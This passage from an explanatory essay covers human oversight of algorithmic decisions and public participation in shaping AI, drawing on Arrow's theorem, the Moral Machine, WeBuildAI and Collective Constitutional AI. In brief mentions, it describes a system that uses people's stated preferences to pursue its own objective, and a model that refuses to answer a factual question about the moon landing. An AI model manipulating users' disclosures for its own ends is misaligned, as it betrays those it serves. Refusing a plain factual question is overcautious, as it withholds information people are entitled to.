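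Defenders of human oversight can accept these findings but argue that most come from people working in poor conditions. Gaube and colleagues divide an overseer's needs into human factors, such as knowledge and motivation; technical factors, such as a clear display; and organisational factors, such as time and defined responsibilities. The participants in Green and Chen's experiments had little of this, while the Allegheny screeners had experience, records and supervisors.

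Some changes have worked in experiments. Green himself cites studies in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to form their own view first. But early evidence suggests that users dislike interfaces that make them rely less on the AI. Training reduces some forms of automation bias but does not eliminate it. Explanations have worked less well, though many policies rely on them.

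An organisation can also change which cases people review, or what happens when they disagree with the model. The table shows two such changes to the loan example. In one, the bank overturns a decision only if a second reviewer, working independently, agrees with the first. In the other, a single officer reviews only the 100 decisions the model is least certain about, which include 30 of its 50 errors. Each reviewer still catches 60% of the errors she sees and disagrees with 10% of the correct decisions.

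| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| One officer reviews everything | 30 | 95 | 115 |
| Two officers must agree to overturn | 18 | About 10 | About 42 |
| One officer reviews 100 uncertain cases | 18 | 7 | 39 |

Both arrangements reduce errors, although neither makes any individual reviewer better at her job. The second officer would add little work, because she would see only the 125 decisions that the first wanted to overturn. But these results depend on favourable assumptions. Two officers who read the same misleading file will tend to make the same mistake, and if the second always agrees with the first, the number of errors returns to 115. Reviewing only uncertain cases misses the errors that the model makes with high confidence. For example, a model that reads 2011 as the applicant's birth year may refuse her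 with high confidence.

The bank can find out which situation it is in by testing its reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends planting known errors to see whether the overseer catches them. The bank would need to plant correct decisions too, to learn how many errors she adds as well as how many she catches. It should also keep planted errors about as rare as real ones, because an officer who expects half of her files to be wrong will be more suspicious than usual. If 5% of files contain an error, the bank needs 2,000 files to test her on 100 errors.

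Green is sceptical about how much such changes can achieve, though he calls it an open empirical question. Governments usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. He thinks checking the predictions is harder than making them. His argument is strong for forecasts, where the reviewer would have to predict better than the model who will miss court. It is weaker for wrong inputs and missing facts, because an officer can read the date on a passport without being better than the model at forecasting. So far, the evidence supports using human reviewers for errors they can check against separate information, and testing them before relying on them for anything else.

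### Who takes the blame

Green's other main finding is that requiring human oversight can make a flawed system seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether judges could consult COMPAS at sentencing. COMPAS is a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required warnings with the score and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this circular. If the score cannot change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, a warning does not make it accurate enough.

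Wilson and colleagues use the word "humanwashing", modelled on "greenwashing", for claims about a "human in the loop" that make a system sound safe without showing what the human does. According to Green, Austria's public employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job-seekers receive, but when people criticised the algorithm, the service called it only a "second opinion" that its staff would review.

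If something goes wrong, the presence of a reviewer also affects who gets the blame. In the first known case of its kind in the United States, police in Detroit arrested a Black man solely because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his face. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation. So did the police chief, who called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" on national television and said that facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

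Madeleine Clare Elish, whose work Green cites, calls this role a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, even one she had little control over, and this protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

The Detroit operators did have some control. Green describes the match as clearly incorrect and accepts that they could have investigated more thoroughly. A detective who can compare two faces and look for other evidence, but does neither, deserves some of the blame. According to Sterz and colleagues, how fair that blame is depends on whether the detective had the power, information and self-control to do better.

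But police leaders, not the detective, chose the software. They introduced it despite opposition, in the American city with the largest share of Black residents, although researchers had found that such systems were less accurate on Black faces. The police chief admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time, which means four of every 100 matches would be right. If officers rejected nine in ten of the false matches and kept every true one, about ten false matches would remain alongside the four true ones, so most of the people they investigated would still be the wrong ones. Even officers much more careful than the detective would have needed other evidence before every arrest.

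Rahwan's argument for accountability is a good reason to hold the detective responsible for making an arrest without other evidence. It also applies to the chief who adopted the software and the vendors who sold it, since they could have prevented errors that no detective could. Disciplining only the officers may make the next detective more careful, but it gives the chief and the vendors no reason to replace a system that is almost always wrong.

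## Who counts as affected, and can they agree?

Detroit's police leaders introduced their facial recognition software despite opposition. If they had first needed the consent of the people it affected, someone would have had to list those people. The list might include residents whom officers could arrest by mistake, victims of crime who want the culprit found, and everyone who walks past a camera. These people want different things, so they would also have needed a way to reach one decision.

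*The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice* (Warren, 2017) traces the idea behind such a list at least to Roman private law, which held that what touches all must have the approval of all. Political philosophers now call it the all-affected principle: everyone affected by a decision should have a right to take part in making it.

### The boundary problem

Suppose a company wants a model to reject most job applications before a recruiter reads any. The model can favour long work experience, which would shut out school leavers, or high scores on a timed test, which would shut out people who know the work but are slow at tests. If only the people harmed by the decision may vote on it, nobody can list the voters until the vote is over, because the result determines which group is harmed.

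Robert Goodin explored this difficulty in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), calling it the problem of constituting the demos, the people who rule in a democracy. Holding a vote on who should vote does not solve it, because someone must first decide who takes part in that vote. The problem is more commonly called the "boundary problem", a name that *Democracy for the 21th century* (2015) credits to a 1983 article by Frederick Whelan. Goodin objects to that name in the opening chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024) because it suggests that lines on a map should determine who decides.

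One fix is to give a vote to everyone whom any of the options could harm, including both school leavers and slow test-takers. Job-seekers abroad would then need a vote too, because the company could spend the same wages on an office there. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) recounts that Goodin accepted the conclusion that, in principle, nearly every person on Earth should have "a vote on virtually everything".

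Goodin admitted that this is impractical and suggested looking for the feasible arrangement that comes closest. Lagerspetz replied that the principle then no longer helps to draw a boundary, which is what people wanted it for. If the whole world cannot vote on the hiring model, the company's whole country is not necessarily the next best choice, because the reasons against asking the world may also apply to the country.

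Lagerspetz also gives a narrower version, which includes only competent adults whose interests the decision is likely to affect significantly. This version still leaves much open in the case of the hiring model.

| Group | What the model does to them | Why their place is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Current applicants | It determines whether a recruiter reads their files | Each has a reason to favour whatever rule suits her |
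| Rejected applicants | They lose a chance of work and may never learn why | They are scattered and have no further dealings with the company |
| Staff | They work with whoever gets the job, and recruiters may lose their own | They may prefer people like themselves |
| Rival firms | They compete for the same candidates | A good model harms them without wronging them |
| Future applicants | They inherit the rule | Nobody knows who they are, and some are still children |

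A rival firm that loses good candidates suffers a real, possibly significant loss, but most people would call that ordinary competition. Lagerspetz says supporters of the principle need a definition of harm that excludes trivial harms and "nosy" preferences, such as a religious fundamentalist's distress at his neighbours' private lives. People can disagree about that definition too, and they would have to settle on one before negotiations could start.

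*Who Should Decide?* (2024) uses hiring to argue against the principle that people affected by a decision should have a share in making it. Candidates for a university post have more at stake than anyone else, yet it would be absurd to let them choose who gets it. The philosopher Robert Nozick made the same point about marriage, where a rejected suitor may be heartbroken but has no vote on whom the other person marries. The chapter argues that the right decision-makers depend on what a practice is for. Universities hire people to teach and do research well, so they owe candidates fair and professional treatment, but not a share in the decision.

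This is convincing for a single appointment but less so for a rule that a model will apply to 4,000 people. An applicant can help decide whether years spent caring for a parent should count against anyone without judging her own application. Legislators do much the same when they vote on taxes they will have to pay. The chapter's own standard also raises the question of whether applicants should have a say, since they and employers may disagree about what fair treatment is.

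Other philosophers would give a say only to those whom a decision binds. Lagerspetz finds this all-subjected principle in the French Revolution, when Olympe de Gouges argued that because women had the right to mount the scaffold, they should also have the right to enter the legislature. The principle fits a court's risk score, because the court can lock a defendant up. A hiring model doesn't command or threaten anyone, so rejected applicants would have no say in it, even if every employer in the country bought the same one.

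Giving everyone a vote isn't safe either. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects 1,000 people, with a million unaffected people also voting. Goodin expected the million to vote at random and cancel one another out, so the 1,000 would decide the result. But random votes rarely cancel exactly. If each of the million tossed a coin and the 1,000 all voted the same way, the 1,000 would still lose about one time in six. Lagerspetz's own reply is that real people also vote on prejudices and mistaken ideas of their interests. If only 50.1% of the million voted against the 1,000, the 1,000 would lose every time.

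Goodin's 2024 chapter offers a basis for a more practical solution. He observes that people who deal with one another often and on many matters save effort by living under standing rules and one authority, instead of negotiating each time. Citizens can vote on all their state's laws, including those that barely affect them. A country could likewise set up a permanent council of employers, staff and job-seekers to govern all hiring models. Its members would be in place before anyone knew which rule was under discussion, which would remove the circularity. The drawback is that some members would vote on decisions that don't affect them, and some affected people would have no seat.

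### Who speaks for people without an organisation

The council's staff seats are easy to fill if workers have a union they can vote out. Rejected applicants have no union and do not know one another. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) suggest that intermediaries with enough technical knowledge, such as advocacy groups, civil society organisations or regulators, could represent the wider public.

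Lagerspetz would not count every such arrangement as participation. He holds that people take part in a decision through a representative only if they can authorise her. The unborn cannot do this, so someone who speaks for them may improve the decision but does not exercise their rights. The distinction is useful for the hiring council because many future applicants are adults who could choose a delegate if they knew they would one day apply. They have authorised neither the company nor a self-nominated advocacy group to represent them.

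The company does, however, have the addresses of last year's rejected applicants. It could choose delegates from these applicants by lot, and the delegates would probably resemble next year's rejected applicants more than a campaigner would. This method would still leave out people who never applied because the advertisement put them off.

Someone must also decide how much weight each group's view should get. Lagerspetz points out that if people's interests give them a right to take part, it is not obvious that they should all have equal votes, since some have much more at stake. Bachmann and colleagues want a democratic body to set the weights, such as a deliberative council that takes expert advice. Someone would then have to decide who sits on the council, and Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not specified who the stakeholders are.

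### When a majority vote goes in circles

Even when the right people are included, voting may not produce a decision. For example, a social media company might let three equally large groups choose the setting of its content filter. The strict setting blocks every post that contains a word on a published list, the moderate one has a model judge each post in context, and the light one blocks only illegal material. Journalists want as little filtering as possible, so they rank the light setting first. They rank the strict setting second because they can avoid the listed words but cannot predict the model's judgments.

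| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Strict | Moderate | Light |
| Ordinary users | Moderate | Light | Strict |
| Journalists | Light | Strict | Moderate |

Parents and journalists prefer the strict setting to the moderate one, parents and users prefer moderate to light, and users and journalists prefer light to strict. Each setting therefore loses to another by two groups to one, although each group's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

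A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the company first puts strict against moderate and then puts the winner against light, light wins. If it starts with moderate against light, strict wins, and if it starts with light against strict, moderate wins. The company could thus get any setting it wanted and truthfully report that a majority had chosen it.

One might hope that a cleverer voting rule would solve this. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a limit on what any such rule can do. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two, each of whom ranks all the options, with ties allowed. A rule must turn every possible combination of these rankings into one collective ranking, which must also be complete and consistent: if it places *x* at least as high as *y*, and *y* at least as high as *z*, it places *x* at least as high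 as *z*. Arrow showed that no rule can do this while meeting all three of these conditions:

- *Unanimity*: if every voter strictly prefers *x* to *y*, the collective ranking places *x* above *y*.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of *x* and *y* depends only on how the voters rank *x* against *y*.
- *No dictator*: there is no voter whose strict preferences always become the collective ones, whatever the others want.

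The theorem is narrower than a proof that collective choice is impossible or arbitrary. It applies only when there are three or more options, and majority voting works well when there are two. It also covers only rules that must handle every possible set of rankings, and real preferences may be more orderly. If all three groups judged the filter only by how much it blocks, and each liked a setting less the further it was from their favourite, there would be no cycle and the middle group's choice would beat any other. The theorem also assumes that voters supply only rankings. It does not apply to a rule that uses the strength of their preferences, though someone then has to justify comparing one person's strength of feeling with another's. A society can also give up one of the theorem's conditions. The one usually suggested is independence, which developers of language models have often given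 up without intending to.

### Ratings are already votes

Training a language model on many people's pooled comparisons of outputs amounts to a Borda count. In a Borda count with three options, each voter gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her last, and the option with the most points wins. But according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, researchers originally designed the training method to learn from one person.

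A small example shows why the two coincide. A user asks a chatbot about a risky diet, and 100 raters compare a blunt answer, a cautious answer and a refusal two at a time, with each pair coming up equally often. Sixty raters prefer the blunt answer, then the cautious one, then the refusal. The other 40 prefer the cautious answer, then the refusal, then the blunt answer.

| Output | Wins against blunt | Wins against cautious | Wins against refusal | Average | Borda points |
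|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 120 |
| Cautious | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 140 |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 40 |

The model learns to favour the output that wins most of its comparisons, which is also the one with the most Borda points. Here that is the cautious answer, although 60 of the 100 raters preferred the blunt one, which would have won if the developer had left out the refusal. Including a refusal that had no chance of winning changed the winner, which violates Arrow's independence condition. A developer can therefore influence the result by choosing which outputs people compare.

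The cautious answer may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last. But nobody chose the rule that favours such compromises, and the raters do not know they are voting. Bachmann and colleagues note that developers typically collect these comparisons from paid annotators and resolve the annotators' disagreements only implicitly. They cite a proposal by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues to choose the voting rule deliberately.

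Changing the voting rule would not correct a poor choice of raters, such as raters who mostly overlook some form of discrimination. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest recruiting raters from the people a harm would affect most directly, who also tend to know more about it, or even giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. The developer then faces the boundary problem again, because it has to decide who those people are.

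### Forty million answers about crashes

The Moral Machine, the website that Rahwan and his colleagues built, shows how differently people may answer a question about AI. Visitors chose whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not stop. The possible victims varied in number, age, sex, fitness, social status and species, and in whether they were crossing the road legally. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, reports the results from about 40 million decisions, made in ten languages by people in 233 countries and territories.

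Worldwide, people tended to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues sorted countries into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes many Asian countries, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern cluster, which includes much of Latin America. People from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

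A carmaker that wanted to follow these preferences would have to decide whether to program its cars differently in Japan and Brazil. A worldwide average would not represent worldwide agreement, and it would depend on who chose to visit the site. Young, educated men were over-represented among the visitors.

The answers may also be quick reactions rather than what philosophers call considered judgments, which people reach calmly, with the relevant facts, and still hold after hearing objections. Visitors to the Moral Machine could answer in seconds without giving a reason or hearing from anyone who disagreed. They also knew exactly who would die in each dilemma, whereas engineers mostly set speeds and distances that shift small risks between people the car cannot identify. Someone who would spare a doctor over a homeless man on the website might be appalled to find that preference in her car's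 software.

Despite this objection, a regulator can use the answers to identify which rules are likely to provoke anger, and where. But an agreement depends on what people would accept after thinking about the rules, and the answers are poor evidence of that.

### Voting at each stage of development

Bachmann and colleagues respond to disagreement by identifying many smaller decisions in building an AI system and matching each to a suitable voting method. In one of their examples, stakeholders might accept a job application filter only if its bias is low enough. The table adapts their stages to the hiring model.

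| Stage | What people could decide | A suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Which tests the model must pass, and how well | Elect a small set of tests, then take the median of the proposed pass marks |
| Training data | What mix of past applications it learns from | Divide the data according to support for each type |
| Labelling | Which past applications count as good | Combine the labellers' votes, or record their disagreement |
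| Choice of architecture | How much accuracy to give up for a model that people can understand | Let groups veto designs that they find unacceptable |
| Fine-tuning | Which values should guide it | Elect a set of principles |

The median is attractive because nobody gains much by exaggerating. Suppose five groups would tolerate gaps of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 20 percentage points between the model's acceptance rates for men and women. The median is 4. If the last group raises its answer to 50 to loosen the limit, the median is still 4, while the average rises from 6.4 to 12.4. Choosing the tests and the pass marks together is harder, and Bachmann and colleagues know of no research on how to do it.

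They also propose ways to check whether a finished system responds to the preferences people state. They treat the system as a function that takes a request and everyone's preferences and returns an output. A tester can run it on many requests, with and without one group's preferences, and count how often stating those preferences leaves the group worse off. This can happen if the system uses what people reveal to pursue its own objective. Requiring that everyone count equally is not enough, because a system that ignores everybody meets that requirement.

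This replaces the vague demand that society control AI with a series of questions people could answer. Arrow's theorem does not prevent groups from setting a limit on a scale or electing several principles at once. But *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* is a conceptual proposal without an experiment, and it leaves the developer with ultimate control over the system. Bachmann and colleagues recognize that a developer could easily abuse this control. Since any architecture has to suit the task, the developer can always cite technical requirements and disregard the public's wishes.

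### Talking first

Deliberation can change people's preferences, which voting takes as given. Suppose the company explains its moderate content filter to the journalists and promises to publish how it judges posts. If they come to prefer moderate to strict, their new ranking is light, moderate, strict. The moderate setting then beats each of the others by two groups to one, which ends the cycle even though each group still has a different favourite.

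In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested whether AI can help with such discussions. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a rational discussion. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. The system drafts several possible group statements, predicts how each member would rank them and selects the winner of a simulated vote. The members criticise that statement, and the system revises it.

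The study involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 56% of comparisons, participants preferred the system's statements to those written by human participants acting as mediators. They also rated the system's statements as clearer and less biased. The groups were less divided after the discussion. The most successful statements followed the majority's position but took dissenters' objections into account. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly that was demographically representative of the country.

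The participants had more time to reflect than visitors to the Moral Machine. They did not argue with one another directly, but the system incorporated their objections into the revised statement. Still, a 56% preference rate is a modest advantage, and endorsing a statement is easier than accepting a loss. A well-written paragraph on content filters might please both parents and journalists because it leaves out which posts to block. The system also applies its own voting rule, using predictions in place of members' votes on drafts they never see. Real bargaining over the filter would be a harder test of the method, because at least two groups would have to give up their first choice.

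### Agreement that nobody gave

For decisions too small or too urgent for a discussion, Levine and colleagues propose what they call resource-rational contractualism, in which an AI system follows a rule or simulates a negotiation, depending on the stakes. It can also imagine what would happen if everyone behaved in a certain way. It should choose the method *m* with the highest expected value of

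(Δ*u*₁ × Δ*u*₂ × … × Δ*u*ₙ) − *C*.

Each Δ*u* is what one person gains from the arrangement the method recommends, and *C* is the cost of using the method. The product of the gains is Nash's measure of a good bargain. A detailed simulation is worthwhile if it is likely to improve the bargain by more than it costs.

Doubling the numbers used to measure one person's gains does not change which bargain Nash's rule picks, but here it doubles the product without doubling the penalty subtracted from it. A change of units alone could therefore lead the system to treat a long simulation as worthwhile. Someone has to set the scale, and so decide how much effort each person's interests deserve.

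Simulated negotiation did very well in Levine and colleagues' experiment, but the cases contained little real conflict. In an early set, a wealthy stranger asked a man to do something to his neighbour's property. In the cases where breaking the usual rule was right, the stranger offered more than a million dollars for trivial damage, such as sticking a few plastic forks in the lawn. In the later cases about AI agents, breaking the rule also did minor harm and benefited everyone involved. None of the cases resembled the content filter, where every setting disappoints someone. A model could also have scored well by weighing the harm against the benefit, without working out what the neighbour would say.

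Even an accurate simulation faces an objection that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised against Rawls in *The Original Position* (1973). He wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he did not know what it was worth, and on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday does not oblige him to sell at that price on Wednesday, because a promise binds a person by virtue of having been made, and he never made one.

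Dworkin accepted that imagining a contract may help show that its terms are fair. The terms' authority then comes entirely from the reasons for thinking them fair, and the imagined agreement adds none. If Hank's neighbour comes home to a lawn full of forks, Hank can point out that the damage is slight and offer him half the money, but he cannot say that the neighbour agreed.

Hypothetical consent is defensible when nobody can ask the person concerned. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient relies on what the patient would probably want, and can explain her decision when the patient wakes up. An AI agent that cannot reach the owner of a file is in a similar position if waiting would do serious harm and the owner can complain afterwards. The justification is much weaker for a content filter or a hiring model, because the company has months to ask people and may prefer a simulation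 only to save money. Levine and colleagues recommend actual bargaining for new situations that involve many parties and need a definite agreement. They also suggest that a human committee could accept or reject the results of simulated bargains before developers train a model on them, though only the committee would then have given real consent.

### What a majority may not decide

The instructions for the simulated negotiation required models to ignore all prior assumptions about rights. This was reasonable for isolating one method of moral reasoning, but it would be dangerous in a hiring model or a content filter. An outnumbered group in any negotiation, real or simulated, needs some protection if the others would gain by sacrificing it.

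Not all the conditions that voting theorists study ensure fairness to every stakeholder. Bachmann and colleagues discuss Pareto efficiency, which forbids choosing an outcome if another is better for someone and worse for nobody. They note that an efficient outcome can still be ideal for one stakeholder and terrible for all the rest. Proportionality is more helpful. If a tenth of a platform's users speak a minority language, they should be able to determine about a tenth of the decisions. This is fair if the decisions matter about equally, but it does little to protect the minority if the majority uses one of its decisions to have the platform's filter block the minority's language.

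A veto deals with that case directly. Bachmann and colleagues mention one version for choosing a model's architecture, in which each group can rule out a share of the options roughly in proportion to its size. But if every group can block any setting it dislikes, the three groups in the example may reject all of them, each blocking the one it ranks last. The filter then stays as it is, which favors the group that likes the existing filter best. As in the bargaining over self-driving cars, what happens without an agreement can matter more than the vote.

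Fixed rights block fewer decisions, because they protect particular interests and leave everything else to the vote. Goodin treats this as separate from the boundary problem. A principle of limited government, which keeps public decisions out of people's private lives, applies however large the electorate is. *Defining the demos* (2012) goes further and argues that democrats should focus more on what a group may permissibly do than on who belongs to it.

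Someone still has to interpret the rights, often a court. *Who Should Decide?* recounts a long dispute over whether unelected judges may strike down laws passed by a majority. Jeremy Waldron calls this undemocratic, while Dworkin argued that it can be democratic if it protects the equality that democracy depends on. The chapter suggests asking instead whether such review protects equality, stability and basic rights better than the alternatives. That answer could differ between a country with trusted judges and one without.

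Such a limit would matter in a case like the Moral Machine. Most visitors to the website preferred to save the young, so a carmaker that followed the majority would program its cars to hit an old person rather than a young one. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already ruled this out in 2017, when it rejected any distinction between potential victims by age, sex or other personal features. That rule protects elderly pedestrians even if they didn't take part in the survey and nobody represented them.

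Rights also ease the boundary problem, because they can protect people nobody thought to list. Suppose the company's staff and current applicants vote by a large majority to have the hiring model reject anyone who has been out of work for a year. Parents and carers who will apply five years from now have no vote. If the law forbids employers to disadvantage them without a good reason, one of them can challenge the rule when the model rejects her, without having to show that she should have had a vote.

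## Has stakeholder input changed how AI systems behave?

A legal right can protect someone who had no say in an AI system. Most people who have helped to shape one had a say because a developer or research team consulted them, but they had no right to insist on anything. The effect of such a project depends on who takes part, what they decide, how the system changes in response, and who can refuse those changes.

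### A food charity puts its deliveries to a vote

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects food that shops and caterers would otherwise throw away. When a donor calls, a staff dispatcher picks an organisation to receive the food, such as a shelter or food pantry, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever organisation came to mind, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would save work and share the food more fairly. But many donors are in wealthier areas, so taking food to poorer areas could mean longer drives for volunteers.

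Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, in *WeBuildAI*, a study published in 2019, asked the people involved to settle this trade-off. Over a year they worked with the three staff members who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple who took part together) and six donors. The process had five steps:

1. The researchers chose the facts that the algorithm would consider, based on what stakeholders had told them in earlier interviews. These included driving time, the poverty rate where a recipient's clients live, and the number of weeks since its last donation.
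2. Each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and decided which of the two should get a donation. A computer used the answers to estimate how much each fact mattered to that person.
3. Participants could also write their own rules by awarding points for each fact. One volunteer had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones, and decided while writing the rules that size should not matter.
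4. Fifteen participants compared the model trained on their answers with the one they had written, looked at cases in which the two disagreed, and picked one to represent them. Ten picked the trained model.
5. For every donation, each participant's model ranks all the available recipients. A Borda count combines the rankings, and the dispatcher chooses from the top twelve.

The trained models are simple. Each one scores a recipient by adding up

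*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

where each *x* is a fact about the recipient and each *w* is the weight that the participant gives it. Someone who dislikes long drives would have a negative weight on driving time.

The way the researchers asked affected the answers. One staff member's written rules favoured poor neighbourhoods, but when she compared pairs of recipients she thought about daily operations and favoured short drives. She chose the model trained on her comparisons because she felt it reflected what mattered in practice. The manager of a shelter and food pantry chose his written rules, although they predicted only 76% of his answers on new pairs, compared with 90% for the trained model. He thought that policy should follow from principles and not from case-by-case reactions.

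The participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. All but one wanted this to depend on a group's role, so the researchers averaged their proposals and divided each group's share equally among its members.

| Group | Models | Share of the vote | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | About 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | About 3.2 |
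| Donors | 6 | 11% | About 1.8 |

Nearly everyone gave the staff the largest share because staff know the whole operation, and donors put themselves last. As a result, one employee's model counted for about as much as the models of five recipient organisations.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from 2018. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation gets them all. The index fell from 68 under the dispatchers to 42 under the algorithm. The share of donations going to the half of the organisations that received least rose from 5% to about 20%. The algorithm also sent food to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6% instead of 18.3%, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

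These figures come from a simulation, and Lee and colleagues had not yet tried the system in the field. They also don't show that participation caused the improvement. A program that checks all 380 organisations on the charity's list will probably spread donations more evenly than a busy person relying on memory, whoever sets its weights. Choosing recipients at random spread donations even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32. To isolate the effect of the vote, the researchers would have needed to compare the algorithm with one the staff designed alone. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that the participants' values made a difference, since random choice would not favour those areas.

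Participation had clearer effects on the people involved. One staff member had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. She saw from the volunteers' models that many did not, and realised she had been hearing mainly from the ones who complained. The staff also discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour larger organisations. Most participants came to trust the charity more, but one volunteer trusted it less after she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

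Lee and colleagues explain that the people who eat the food had no vote because they usually do not know where it comes from and the charity had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organisations represented them instead. All but one of the participants were white. The researchers attribute this to relying on volunteers and planned to recruit more widely for the next version.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

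The food algorithm makes only one kind of decision, so a model of each participant can vote on every case. A chatbot answers questions on every subject, so its developers need general rules. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a method called Constitutional AI. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses it to judge which of two responses is better. Training then makes responses like the better one more likely. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can read and debate such principles more easily than the choices of paid raters.

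In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that tests ways of involving the public in decisions about AI, to find out what would happen if members of the public supplied the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The company did not match them by race because its tools did not track race. The researchers also excluded people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, after a pilot without this filter produced poor data.

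The participants used Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. The researchers provided 21 example statements, seven of which drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They cast 38,252 votes and proposed 1,127 statements, which the moderators cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and demands that a constitution could not meet. For example, they rejected a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing.

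Polis then sorted the participants by their voting patterns into two opinion groups. To decide which statements to keep, the researchers calculated a score that they call group-aware consensus:

score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees).

If 95% of one group and 60% of the other agree with a statement, its score is 0.57. The researchers kept statements that scored at least about 0.72, the score when 85% of each group agrees. They would therefore have dropped this statement, even though most people in both groups support it.

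*Alignment as Jurisprudence* welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but calls it a kind of majority rule. The score does stop the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, but it protects only the groups that the software finds. If wheelchair users made up 3% of each group, a statement could pass even if all of them opposed it. In this case, the public did support a principle about being accessible to people with disabilities, a subject that Anthropic's constitution did not specifically focus on.

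The researchers kept a good deal of control over the result. They set the cut-off so that the public constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, because they thought their training method was more likely to work on a document of similar length. They merged similar statements and turned each one into an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the resulting concepts also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and focused more on what the model should do than on what it should avoid.

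The public did not decide what the model should do when principles conflict. A participant could agree that the AI should be as helpful as possible and also that it should not say racist or sexist things, but was not asked which mattered more if a user wanted help with a racist joke. Rahwan's algorithmic social contract is meant to settle such trade-offs, but Huang and colleagues left them to the model and name this as a limitation.

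Researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions to measure the effect of the public's principles. This is a much better test than comparing the food algorithm with human dispatchers, because any consistent difference between the models should come from the principles.

The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found them about equally helpful. The difference in harmlessness was barely statistically significant, and raters would prefer the better model only about 53% of the time. The paper labels this score inconsistently, so it is unclear which model did better.

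The models differed more consistently on social bias. The researchers asked questions that the models had too little information to answer, to see whether they would rely on stereotypes. The public model relied on them less than the standard model in all nine categories tested, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability.

The public model was also 2 to 3 percentage points less likely to reflect the political opinions of Americans, from the very conservative to the very liberal. This probably follows from the participants' request for an impartial AI, since the public model more often declined to give a political opinion. But it was more likely to answer questions about factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific evidence, while the standard model refused to reply.

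The experiment shows that changing who writes a constitution can change a model's behaviour without making it noticeably less capable. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether the model followed the public's principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that how closely a model trained in this way follows any specific principle in its constitution had not been investigated. *C3AI* also reports earlier research in which a few very general principles were enough to make a model relatively harmless, while specific ones helped to steer finer details. If so, the public's influence is likely to appear mostly in details, such as the treatment of disability.

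### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in its public Model Spec, first released in 2024. In February 2025, it announced a revision that drew partly on pilot studies with about 1,000 people (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort that followed in August.

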